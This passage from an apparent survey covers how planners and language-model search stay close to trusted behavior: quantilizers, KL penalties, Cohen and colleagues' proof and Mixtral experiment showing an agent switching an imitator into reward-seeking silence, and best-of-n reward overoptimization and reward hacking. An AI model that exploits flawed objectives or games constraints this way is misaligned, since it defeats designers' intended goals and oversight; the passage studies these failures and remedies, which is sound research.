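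In another test, without human players, the researchers filled the seven seats at random from a pool of eight programs. An equal share of the score would be 14.3%. The program with λ at 0.001 averaged 32.9%, the best search without a penalty 31.3% and pure imitation 7.9%. The difference between the top two is small enough to be due to chance. The 2022 paper on no-press Diplomacy applies the same kind of penalty in training as well as in planning. Meta's program CICERO, also from 2022, keeps its planning close to human play in the full game, where players negotiate in ordinary language.

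### Quantilizers

In these games, the designers want the program to win, and the score measures winning correctly. Staying close to human behavior can also protect against a wrong objective. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. The announcement introduced a proposal by Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the institute, for an agent she calls a quantilizer.

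A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions, such as the distribution of actions that careful people take. It ranks the actions by estimated value, keeps the best ones until they account for a fraction q of the trusted probability, and draws one of these at random in proportion to its trusted probability. When q is 1, it simply samples from the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero, it becomes an ordinary maximizer over the actions that have some trusted probability.

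Let T(a) be the trusted probability of action a and Q(a) the quantilizer's. The actions it keeps have a total trusted probability of q, so it divides each of their probabilities by q to make them add up to one. All other actions get zero. For every action, then,

Q(a) ≤ T(a) / q.

Now suppose each action has a hidden cost c(a), which is never negative and which the value estimates may ignore completely. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all actions gives

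Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) · Σ T(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected damage is at most 1/q times that of the trusted policy, or 100 times when q is 0.01. Suppose the trusted policy chooses evenly among 10,000 plans, and only one of them does any damage, amounting to 1,000 units. That plan has the highest estimated value because it exploits a flaw in the objective.

| Agent | Chance of choosing the flawed plan | Expected damage |
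|---|---|---|
| Trusted policy | 0.01% | 0.1 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1% | 10 |
| Maximizer | 100% | 1,000 |

The same limit applies to good actions. A quantilizer with q at 0.01 would play a brilliant move that people choose once in ten thousand times in at most 1% of cases. To play it every time, q would have to be 0.0001 or less, which would weaken the safety bound to a factor of at least 10,000. (Best-of-n sampling, a common way to search over a language model's outputs, is a close relative.)

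The bound is useful only if the trusted policy's expected harm is very low. With q at 0.01, if the trusted policy causes a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in ten thousand, but if the policy causes one every hundred decisions, the bound guarantees nothing. The harm from an action must also not depend on how many agents take it. A trading plan that is harmless when one person tries it might crash the market if thousands of copies of an agent chose it together. The guarantee also covers only a single draw. An agent that quantilizes ten decisions in a row could make some sequence of ten actions 100^10 times as likely as it was under the trusted policy. To keep the factor at 100, the agent would have to draw the whole plan at once.

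A KL penalty gives a weaker guarantee against rare disasters than a quantilizer does. A quantilizer's KL divergence from its trusted policy is at most ln(1/q), or about 4.6 when q is 0.01. But another policy with a divergence of 4.6 could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million disaster to about 38%. The divergence is an average over everything the policy does, so all of it can come from one outcome while the rest of the policy's behavior stays unchanged. Keeping the probability of that disaster below 1% would require a divergence of no more than about 0.08.

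### When the trusted policy is only a forecast

Both methods assume that the trusted probabilities are correct. In practice, designers usually have a network that predicts what trusted people would do. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that keeping an agent close to such a network may not keep it close to the people the network imitates.

One reason is that KL divergences do not add up like distances. Suppose a person never takes some action and an imitator gives it a probability of one in ten thousand. The divergence of the person from the imitator is 0.0001, so the imitator is nearly perfect by the usual training measure. An agent that always takes the action has a divergence of 9.2 from the imitator, which a generous limit would allow, but its divergence from the person is infinite.

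An imitator is most likely to make such errors in unfamiliar situations. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested Allie on positions from human games and on games of random moves, which lead to positions unlike those in its training data. In the human games, Allie's top choice was always a legal move. In the random games, its top choice was illegal in 3.4% of positions where the player to move was in check, even though its training data contained no illegal moves.

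Cohen and colleagues prove that even an ideal imitator would have a version of this problem. Their imitator assigns a weight to every computer program that might describe the person's behavior, halving the weight for each extra bit of program length. It updates these weights as it observes the person's actions, and its forecast is the weighted average of the programs' forecasts.

The proof pairs each program with an altered copy. The copy makes the same predictions until a particular event first happens, and then predicts that the person will act to obtain almost the highest possible reward. Observations made before the event therefore can't favor one over the other. Their relative weight depends only on how many extra bits the copy needs to describe the event, the reward and the switch. If it needs 20 bits, its weight is about a millionth of the original's. Once the event happens, the imitator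 must give at least that much weight to the reward-seeking behavior.

An agent can therefore switch to nearly optimal reward-seeking with a total KL divergence of at most 20 bits, or about 14 nats, the unit used here. This limit covers the rest of the agent's life because, after the switch, the altered copies predict its behavior and their share of the forecast grows. The result holds even if the imitated people would never act this way. It matters for safety if, as Cohen and colleagues assume, the reward is imperfect and maximizing it would be harmful.

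More training data hardly helps. It makes simple new events rarer, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows extremely slowly. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering road conditions that their data doesn't cover. The theorem shows that such a policy exists within the limit, but not that training would find it. A realistic switch might also need far more than 20 bits, in which case a moderate limit could exclude it.

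Limits on measures other than KL divergence can be worse. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If an agent may differ from a perfect imitator by 0.01 on this measure, then 1% of the time it can take an action that no person would ever take. A finite KL limit forbids this, because it rules out any action to which the imitator gives zero probability.

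### A teacher that learns to stay silent

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument with Mixtral, a language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while an unmodified copy of Mixtral wrote the student's. The agent received a reward between 0 and 1 for each student reply, according to how positive another program judged it. The agent's KL divergence from Mixtral over the whole conversation could not exceed a fixed limit, either 10 or 20. The agent learned by reinforcement and did not search before each word, so the experiment concerns the penalty rather than planning.

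The agent learned to write empty lines. The student then tended to reply with empty lines too, each of which counted as neutral and earned 0.5. Silent exchanges are short, so many of them fit into a conversation of 256 tokens (words or parts of words). The first few empty lines used up much of the budget. After that, Mixtral predicted more silence, so continuing it used very little of the budget. The agent could make the silence last with a budget of 20, but only some of the time with a budget of 10.

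A divergence of 10 corresponds to a behavior with a probability of about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from the human writers than from the model that imitates them. They did not check their doubt against Mixtral's training data.

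They also used GPT-3.5 to compare pairs of conversations. It rated the original Mixtral above the agent with a budget of 10 in 84.7% of pairs, and above the agent with a budget of 20 in 88.7%. Lengthening the conversation without raising the budget did not make silence less frequent, and with a budget of 20 silence became more frequent, although the average divergence per token was lower. A limit that looks strict for each token can therefore allow a large change over a whole conversation.

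This supports the claim that an agent can use a small divergence to switch an imitator into simple behavior that people rarely show. The experiment did not test whether policies with nearly maximal reward are simple in general, and the behavior it produced was rude rather than dangerous. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both Mixtral and the training were too weak to show the full failure described by the theorem.

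### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy changes the imitator and keeps the KL limit. The new imitator gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any description of the person that remains plausible.

| Action | Description 1 | Description 2 | Description 3 | Ordinary average | Cautious imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.297 | 0.20 |
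| C | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |

The cautious probabilities add up to only 0.80, and with the remaining probability of 0.20 the imitator asks a person what to do. If the correct description is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the person would. Any agent within a given KL limit of the imitator is therefore within the same limit of the person. In the example, the ordinary average would let an agent take action C with a finite KL penalty, but the cautious imitator rules it out.

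The agent would need a person available to ask, although an earlier theorem by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda implies that the probability of asking falls toward zero over time. It could also take only actions that every plausible description of the person allows, which excludes any good move that people never make. The imitator requires an impossible amount of computation. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating it with a group of separately trained networks, but they would not rely on this where a mistake could be catastrophic unless they had strong reason to believe that the networks covered every plausible description.

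## Language models that search over their own outputs

Cohen and colleagues trained their agent to depart from its language model. A program can also change a language model's output without training the model, by generating several outputs and choosing one. The choice is usually based on scores from a verifier, which can be a program or a model. Here, the policy prior is the probability the language model assigns to a text, and the base policy is to sample one text from those probabilities and use it.

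### Three ways to search over text

In best-of-n sampling, the program draws n complete answers from the language model and returns the one the verifier scores highest. The policy prior affects only which answers are sampled, so an unlikely answer is returned if it is sampled and scores higher than the others.

Step-level beam search applies the verifier to unfinished answers. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) studies this method on mathematics problems. In one configuration, the program writes 64 possible first steps, keeps the eight with the best scores and writes eight continuations of each. It repeats this until it has eight complete solutions. The program never returns to a step it has discarded.

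Tree search can return to a branch it neglected earlier. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes MCTS for reasoning with the same PUCT rule as AlphaGo's successors, where P(a) is the language model's probability of writing a particular step. Go has at most a few hundred moves per turn, but the number of possible next sentences is practically unlimited, so the program searches only among steps the language model has generated. A step with a tiny prior may therefore never enter the tree.

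### When every answer is unlikely

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token in a 200-token answer has a probability of 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰. A Go move with a probability of one in ten thousand is strange, but nearly every long answer, even the most ordinary, is far less probable than that.

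The most probable text can be unusual. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates this with a source that produces A with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.2. Over 100 letters, the most probable sequence is all As, but it appears only about twice in ten billion attempts. It is about a trillion times as likely as any particular sequence with 20 Bs, but there are so many such sequences that together they make up about 10% of all outputs. Most outputs fall in what information theory calls the typical set, where the average probability per token is close to what the source normally produces.

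It is therefore more useful to ask how often the model produces a type of answer, such as any solution that ends in 42, than how probable one exact wording is. From here on, an unlikely answer means one of a type that the model rarely produces.

Early research on machine translation showed that a perfect search for the most probable text can produce terrible translations. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) searched for the most probable German translation of each of 2,169 English sentences under a neural translation model. The search could drop a partial translation once its probability fell below that of the best complete translation found so far, because adding words can only lower the probability. The paper measured quality with BLEU, which gives a translation a higher score the more it overlaps with a human translation.

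| Search | BLEU | Most probable translation missed | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (most probable next token) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, keeping 10 candidates | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. For example, a 20-token translation in which every token has a probability of 0.7 has a total probability of 0.0008, so it is less probable than an empty translation with a probability of 0.001. Beam search worked well only because it failed to find the most probable translation. Forbidding very short translations did not solve the problem, because exact search then tended to choose translations just above the limit. When Stahlberg and Byrne fixed the length at that of the human translation, exact search scored slightly higher than beam search (37.9 against 37.0) on the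 sentences they could test.

*MAP's not dead yet* (2023) applied the same exact search to larger language models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. According to *Making the Most of your Model* (2024), the problem persisted in larger models, but when a model trained to follow instructions had a most probable output that was not empty, that output was usually good.

Likelihood can help in choosing among answers to the same question. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) raises the probability of each complete text to a power, which favors likely texts, and then samples from the resulting distribution. The method needs no verifier or further training, and on reasoning tasks it matched and sometimes beat a model trained by reinforcement learning. A later paper with the same main title, *Reasoning with Sampling* (2026), notes that the answers a model rates as more probable for a fixed prompt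 tend to be correct more often.

Sharpening whole texts differs from favoring likelier tokens because sharpening whole texts takes into account what follows each token. Suppose the first token of a text can be A, with probability 0.4 and a single possible continuation, or B, with probability 0.6 and six equally likely continuations. Squaring the token probabilities and renormalizing gives B a 69% chance. Squaring the probabilities of the complete texts instead gives A a total of 0.16 and B a total of 6 × 0.01 = 0.06, so A has a 73% chance after renormalizing.

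### How far best-of-n moves from the model

We can calculate how far best-of-n sampling can depart from the language model. Define an answer's rank x as the share of the model's answers that score below it, and assume for now that no two answers tie. A single answer from the model is equally likely to have any rank between 0 and 1, so the density of x is 1. The best of n answers has a rank below x only if all n do, which has probability xⁿ, so the density of its rank is n·xⁿ⁻¹.

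Best-of-n changes how often each rank appears, but not which answers appear at a given rank. The KL divergence between the two distributions is therefore

∫ n·xⁿ⁻¹ · log(n·xⁿ⁻¹) dx = log n + (n − 1) · (average of log x).

The average of log x for the best of n answers is −1/n, so the divergence is

log n − (n − 1)/n.

*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that for real text the formula log n − (n − 1)/n is an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n from the original model, because the model can produce the same answer more than once. If a model had only two possible answers, each with probability one half, best-of-10 would have a divergence of about 0.69, while the formula gives 1.40.

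A separate limit is that best-of-n can make a type of answer at most n times as likely as it is in a single sample, because it can return that type only if at least one of the n samples is of that type. The last column below applies this limit to a type that the model produces once in 10,000 attempts.

| n | Bound on the KL divergence | Highest possible chance of returning the rare type |
|---|---|---|
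| 10 | 1.40 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 9.5% |

Best-of-n therefore protects against rare disasters in the same way as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, and this protection weakens as n grows.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

The verifier for open-ended writing is often a reward model, a network trained to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Its score is a proxy for the quality the designers want. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a search pushes such a score too high. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 comparisons, then trained smaller proxy models on most of them.

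As n increased, the gold score of the answer with the best proxy score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting point at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, the peak would come at a divergence of 4, or an n of about 147, and all the gain would be gone at a divergence of 16, or an n of about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from experiments with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000.

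Larger reward models and more training data gave better gold scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the search than a smaller one, but their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence.

The optimizer's curse alone would not make the gold score fall. If a verifier's errors are independent of quality and both follow normal distributions, expected quality always rises with the score, though by less than the score does. Gao and colleagues conclude that the proxy's errors must have some other pattern. The errors may, for example, be largest among the best-scoring answers.

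*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) uses the mathematics of extreme values to work out when best-of-n keeps improving and when it declines. To see why the extremes matter, suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the correct answers' scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, while the wrong answers' scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5.

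| n | Average top score among correct answers | Average top score among wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.16 | 1.74 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 3.37 |
| 1,000 | 4.04 | 4.56 |

The verifier rates correct answers higher on average, which helps a small search. In a large search, the highest-scoring answer is usually wrong because wrong answers' scores are more spread out.

More training data for the verifier helps, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and found that the largest gain in gold score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. That square root rises by only 40% over this 500-fold increase in data.

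### A verifier that is right on average

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, connect over-optimization directly to unlikely answers. Apart from constants and logarithms, they show that best-of-N falls short of a good comparison policy by at most

C/N + ε√N,

when the true quality of an answer lies between 0 and 1. C measures how rare good answers are. If 10% of the model's answers are good and the comparison policy picks only from those, C is 10. The verifier's error on the model's usual answers is ε, the root of the average squared error.

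The first term shrinks as the program draws more answers, and the second grows. With C at 10 and ε at 0.01, both are 0.1 at N = 100. At N = 8,192 the first is about 0.001 and the second about 0.9, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which the loss grows this way.

A small average error can hide a large error on rare answers. Suppose a model produces one type of worthless answer once in 10,000 attempts, and a verifier rates that answer as perfect but scores everything else correctly. The verifier's ε is then only 0.01. If no other answer gets a perfect score, best-of-100 returns the worthless answer 1% of the time, and best-of-10,000 returns it 63% of the time.

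Huang and colleagues' remedy, InferenceTimePessimism, limits how much more likely any answer can become. It gives each answer a weight of

max(0, (score − λ)/β),

with λ set so that the average weight is 1, and then draws an answer with a probability proportional to its weight. The designers choose β, and a larger β makes the choice more cautious. With β at 0.2, four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 have chances of 0%, 4%, 42% and 54%, whereas best-of-four would always return the last. Once β is fixed, drawing more answers cannot push performance below a guaranteed level.

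They tested both methods on GSM8K (school mathematics), the mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and MATH (competition problems). On GSM8K with the smallest verifier, OASST, the accuracy of best-of-N first rose and then fell. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the language model Phi-3-Mini without search, with best-of-N at 8,192 samples.

| Task | Verifier | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
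|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GSM8K | ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +13.1% | +12.4% |
| MMLU | OASST | −5.6% | −0.7% |
| MMLU | ARMO-RM | +16.2% | +21.1% |
| MATH | OASST | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| MATH | ARMO-RM | +21.7% | +26.7% |

With the larger verifier, the model was still much more accurate with 8,192 samples than without search. Many of the differences between the two methods are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors the remedy, because the researchers used the best β for each task but did not look for the best N. They suspect that best-of-N does comparatively well here because grading on these tasks depends only on whether the final answer is right.

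### Stopping before the peak

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) propose finding the best number of samples in advance. In their simplest example, true quality is proportional to x¹²(1 − x), where x is the rank of the verifier's score on a scale from 0 to 1. Quality rises until about the 92nd percentile and then falls to zero at the top. The expected quality of best-of-n peaks at 12 or 13 samples, where it is 3.6 times that of a single sample. This ratio falls to 1.4 at n = 100 and 0.18 at n = 1,000.

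Their algorithm, HedgeTune, estimates this peak from a set of answers with both verifier scores and true scores. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is nearly uniform when λ is low and approaches ordinary best-of-n as λ increases.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 summaries of a single Reddit post and altered the verifier so that it ranked the best ones in reverse. Even when only the top 5% were reversed, tuned soft best-of-n scored about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. A more realistic test used 800 instructions with 12,600 responses each, and took a larger reward model's scores as the true scores. With some verifiers, quality rose and then fell as n grew, while with others it fell from the start, so a single sample was best. The rise and fall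 was clearer when the verifier had been trained on fewer comparisons or when a quarter of its training labels were wrong.

HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected quality changes direction at most once as n grows. This is true if quality itself changes direction at most once as the verifier's score rises, but the theorem is stated for any relation between quality and score, which is too broad. For example, suppose the good answers are those in the bottom half of the verifier's ranking and those between its 98th and 99.8th percentiles. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 52% of the time with one sample, 16% with ten, 69% with 100 and 14% with 1,000. In such cases, HedgeTune could settle on a budget that is only locally best. It also needs true scores for calibration, so it suits tasks where a better judge exists but is too slow or expensive to use every time.

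The harm from a larger search can be limited to certain tasks. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested models that control robots from images and written instructions. In one group of tasks with an imperfect verifier, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 samples to 70% with 75, but the researchers had selected this group because it showed a strong effect. Over all 60 cases, safe completion rose from 43.8% with one sample to 47.0% with 75, and a perfect verifier raised it to 49.8%. Safety violations fell from 10.3% to 9.1% with the imperfect verifier and to 4.5% with the perfect one.

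### Verifiers that discard correct solutions

A verifier that scores unfinished solutions can also stop the search from reaching a correct one. Yu and colleagues compared step-level beam search with independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH, using two 7-billion-parameter language models. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

The experiments used two types of verifier. An outcome value model estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer, and a process reward model judges whether each step is correct. On GSM8K, with one finished solution, coverage was more than 20 percentage points higher for beam search guided by a process reward model than for independent sampling. Beam search was behind once there were 16 solutions, and it trailed by about five points at 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search guided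 by an outcome value model at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32. Coverage rose with more solutions under both methods, but more slowly under search.

The gap at 32 solutions was largest on hard problems, even though search should help most there. On MATH, the outcome value model lowered coverage by 3.1 points at the easiest level and 23.9 points at the hardest. The loss at the hardest level grew to 32.8 points when the training data contained no problems of that difficulty.

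Yu and colleagues looked for the cause by completing each partial solution several times to see whether it could still lead to the right answer. In 77–89% of the failed searches guided by an outcome value model, the program had generated at least one promising partial solution at some step, but the verifier rejected every promising one at that step. Independent sampling avoids this because no verifier can end an attempt early.

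Their first remedy was to choose partial solutions at random, giving those with higher scores a better chance. This made the program 1.6 to 11.8 percentage points more likely to keep a promising partial solution. The second was to complete each partial solution once and score the result, which helped by up to six points. This second remedy worked best when the program ignored the verifier's score for the unfinished solution. Both gains were measured at individual selection steps, so they do not show how many more problems the full search would solve.

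Coverage also favors independent sampling because a problem counts as solved if even one of 32 solutions is correct, although a user still has to find that solution. Yu and colleagues point out that finding it is no obstacle in theorem proving and programming, where a program can check the results.

### Exact checkers

An exact checker accepts an output only if it meets a precise specification. A proof checker, for example, tests every step of a proof written in a formal language. The probability that the language model assigns to a proof doesn't affect whether the proof is valid, and more attempts can only raise the chance of finding a valid one. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a valid proof, the model has a 63% chance of finding at least one in 10,000 attempts and a 99.3% chance in 50,000.

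Even a small error rate in the checker can ruin this advantage. Suppose the checker accepts every valid proof but also accepts 1 in every 1,000 invalid ones. If about 1,000 of every 10 million attempts are valid, the checker also accepts about 10,000 invalid proofs, so about 91% of the proofs it accepts are wrong. When correct outputs are this rare, the checker must wrongly accept far fewer outputs than the model gets right.

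Google DeepMind's AlphaProof searches for proofs in the formal language Lean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it among the systems that use MCTS. In 2024 it solved three of that year's six International Mathematical Olympiad problems, after people had translated them into Lean by hand. Lean's checker ensures that a proof establishes the formal statement, but it cannot detect a mistake in the translation, so a surprising proof could be valid without solving the original problem.

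AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, searches over programs. Language models propose changes to a program, an evaluator runs and scores the new version, and the best versions become starting points for further changes. The system found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous method needed. Anyone can check this result by algebra, no matter how unlikely the language models rated it. Google DeepMind also used AlphaEvolve to improve job scheduling in Google's data centers, but those scores came from a simulation and are reliable only to the extent that it matches the real data centers.

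Ordinary program tests fall between these cases. A test shows exactly whether a program gives the right output for one input, but a program that passes 100 tests may fail on the next input. If the tests for a sorting program contain only lists without repeated numbers, a program that sorts correctly but deletes duplicates will pass them all. A long search is more likely than a short one to find such a program.

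### What laboratories have disclosed

Google DeepMind has described the searches in AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve, but developers have published much less about how general-purpose frontier models produce their answers. Huang and colleagues note that developers widely use best-of-N and similar methods in the later stages of training such models, though the finished model may not search when it answers a user. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI laboratory, tried to use MCTS in training R1, its 2025 reasoning model, but reported that it could not make the method scale.

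A surprising answer is weak evidence that a model searched for it. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) distinguishes a reward that guides one search from a reward that changes the model's parameters over many training episodes. Training can make a once-rare answer common enough that the model may produce it in a single attempt. A model can also write out several approaches in one long text and reject some of them, without any outside program comparing candidates. In the 2025 experiments with power sampling, sampling from an unmodified model matched the accuracy of a model trained by reinforcement learning, so someone who saw only the answers would have had trouble telling which system had searched.

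## Whether people can predict or explain a planner's unlikely choices

Someone who cannot tell how a system reaches its choices may still be able to predict how well it will do. *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), an essay by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues this with two examples. In one, the chess champion Garry Kasparov plays a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would predict the same move for either of them in any position. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only his forecast of who will win. In the other, a friend drives Yudkowsky to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He is confident that they will arrive, though he cannot predict any of the turns.

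In most of this section, "the model" means a person's forecast of what the agent will do next, which may differ greatly from the agent's policy prior.

### Confidence in the result

*Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference Arbital, says that when people think about a sufficiently intelligent program, they become less sure of its exact actions and more sure of the outcome. The entry names this state of mind after the novelist Vernor Vinge, because an editor had told him that nobody could write his planned story about a human with amplified intelligence. Someone who could always predict the moves of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat Kasparov, could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

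That argument is about predicting every move unaided. People might still be able to predict many of the moves, or they could run a second copy of the program.

Arbital also describes an imaginary player called RandomBlue, which draws each move from the probabilities an observer gives to Deep Blue's possible moves. The observer therefore makes the same forecast of the next move for both players, but different forecasts of how the game will go. If Deep Blue makes a move the observer thought unlikely, the observer should suspect that the move is better than it looks, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably just bad. *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), another of Yudkowsky's essays, claims that the more a superior opponent's move surprises him, the more confident he becomes that he will lose. One reader replied that moves chosen at random have the opposite effect, since each surprising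 blunder makes him more confident of winning.

Other readers objected that predictable results do not require intelligence. A pinball bounces unpredictably but ends up in the hole. *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the first essay, adds that many tosses of a fair coin will come up heads about half the time. In both cases, the probabilities of the individual bounces or tosses are enough to calculate the result. Deep Blue's results cannot be calculated from its move probabilities alone, because RandomBlue has the same probabilities and plays much worse.

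A thermostat is a better counterexample. It keeps a room at 20°C by taking whatever action brings the temperature back, although nobody can predict when the heating will switch on. The reader who suggested it concluded that there is nothing mysterious about predicting a result without predicting the actions. That prediction still requires knowing the thermostat's setting and knowing that the heater is powerful enough. Predicting a planner's results likewise requires knowing its objective and knowing that it is competent in the case at hand.

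### When surprise should reduce confidence

The effect of a surprising move on an observer depends on how sure the observer already was of the program's competence. Suppose a program that evaluates the position correctly has a 0.1% chance of playing a move that looks bad, and that any such move is better than it looks. Suppose a program that evaluates the position incorrectly has a 5% chance of playing a move that looks bad. With these invented figures, Bayes' rule gives the following results.

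| Confidence beforehand that the program understands the position | Confidence after the strange move |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 95% |
| 99% | 66% |
| 90% | 15% |

The first row is the only one in which the observer should still be fairly sure that the move is good. A program's overall record may justify the 99.9% figure for ordinary positions, but not for unfamiliar ones. KataGo misjudged looped groups despite its excellent record. The amateurs who thought AlphaGo was playing badly after Lee Sedol's move 78 were right.

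Being hard to predict is also not evidence of competence. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that an agent could search among options that people find hard to think about and still be less competent than they are. Its strategies would surprise people but work no better than people's own.

Even a very capable agent may be unable to control the result. AI Impacts, a research group, notes that in chaotic systems, a small uncertainty about the starting conditions makes some things impossible for any intelligence to predict, although their statistics may remain predictable. An agent that needs to predict those things cannot guarantee a particular outcome. But in a very simple closed game such as tic-tac-toe, people already know the best play, so they can often predict both the moves and the result.

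### Mistakes about the objective

The airport passenger also assumes that the driver wants to get him to his flight. If the driver thinks the flight leaves from a different airport, driving well will get them to the wrong airport sooner. Similarly, a competent planner with a badly specified objective tends to produce a result its designers did not want.

Observers can also be wrong about an objective that the designers specified correctly. For example, people judged AlphaGo's slack moves by the size of its lead.

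Arbital suggests that people can infer an agent's goal from the consequences of its past actions and then predict similar consequences. This works only if the past cases distinguish between the possible goals. A program that maximizes its lead and one that maximizes its chance of winning may play alike in close games but differently when far ahead. An observer who had seen only close games could predict that either program would win, but not by how much.

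### When people need to know the actions

People may correctly predict the result a planner will reach but not the actions it will take to get there, which may be what matters most. A passenger can be confident of reaching the airport without knowing whether the driver will speed or run a red light. A pedestrian needs to know where the car will be in the next two seconds, and can't work that out from its destination. Likewise, a Hanabi player must interpret each of a partner's moves before the final score is known.

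*Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) presents unpredictability as an impossibility result for AI safety. The result would be a serious obstacle if safety required people to foresee every exact action of an agent smarter than themselves, but people can often rule out dangerous actions without predicting which of the others the agent will choose. For example, a chess program that considers only legal moves will make a legal move, even if nobody can foresee which one. Similarly, a separate speed limiter can keep a robot from moving too fast, whatever its planner chooses. Quantilizers offer weaker protection because they limit only how much more likely a harmful action can become.

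The same approach applies to an agent that designs its own successor. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, the agent must decide whether to approve the design without knowing the successor's exact actions. It can reason about them only in general terms, such as "before taking any action, the successor will check that the reactor stays below its temperature limit." The agent could prove such a statement without listing the actions, but the statement protects only against the dangers it covers.

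### Legible, predictable and explicable behavior

Robot designers have to make these distinctions precise because people work beside their machines. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) defines a motion as predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects, and as legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion.

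Their model assumes that people expect efficient motion. After seeing part of a path, an observer gives each possible goal G a probability proportional to

P(G) · exp(V(start, G) − C(path so far) − V(here, G)),

where P(G) is the goal's probability beforehand, C is the cost of the path so far, and V(x, G) is the lowest cost of getting from x to G. A goal therefore becomes less likely the more the path departs from an efficient route to it.

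For example, suppose cost is distance and a robot hand starts 5 units from a shelf that holds two equally likely cups, one 1 unit to the left of the point straight ahead and the other 1 unit to the right. If the hand moves directly toward the right-hand cup, the observer gives that cup a probability of 59% at the halfway point. If the hand instead swings out one unit farther to the right, the probability at the same distance from the shelf is 73%. The second path is therefore more legible, but it is less predictable because it is about 7% longer and less like what someone who knew the goal would expect.

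Dragan and colleagues tested this difference with videos of a moving point, a robot and a person. They measured legibility by asking viewers to stop the video as soon as they knew the goal. For predictability, they told viewers the goal and asked them to imagine the motion, then rate how well the video matched it. The results supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict, so a robot that moves as people expect may take longer to reveal what it is reaching for.

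*Explicability? Legibility? Predictability? Transparency? Privacy? Security?* (Chakraborti, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2019) compares the terms in its title across automated planning, where a program works out a sequence of actions that reaches a goal.

| Property | What a person can do |
|---|---|
| Legibility | Infer the agent's goal from its actions so far |
| Predictability | Infer its remaining actions from its actions so far |
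| Explicability | Recognize the plan as one they would expect, given their own model of the agent |

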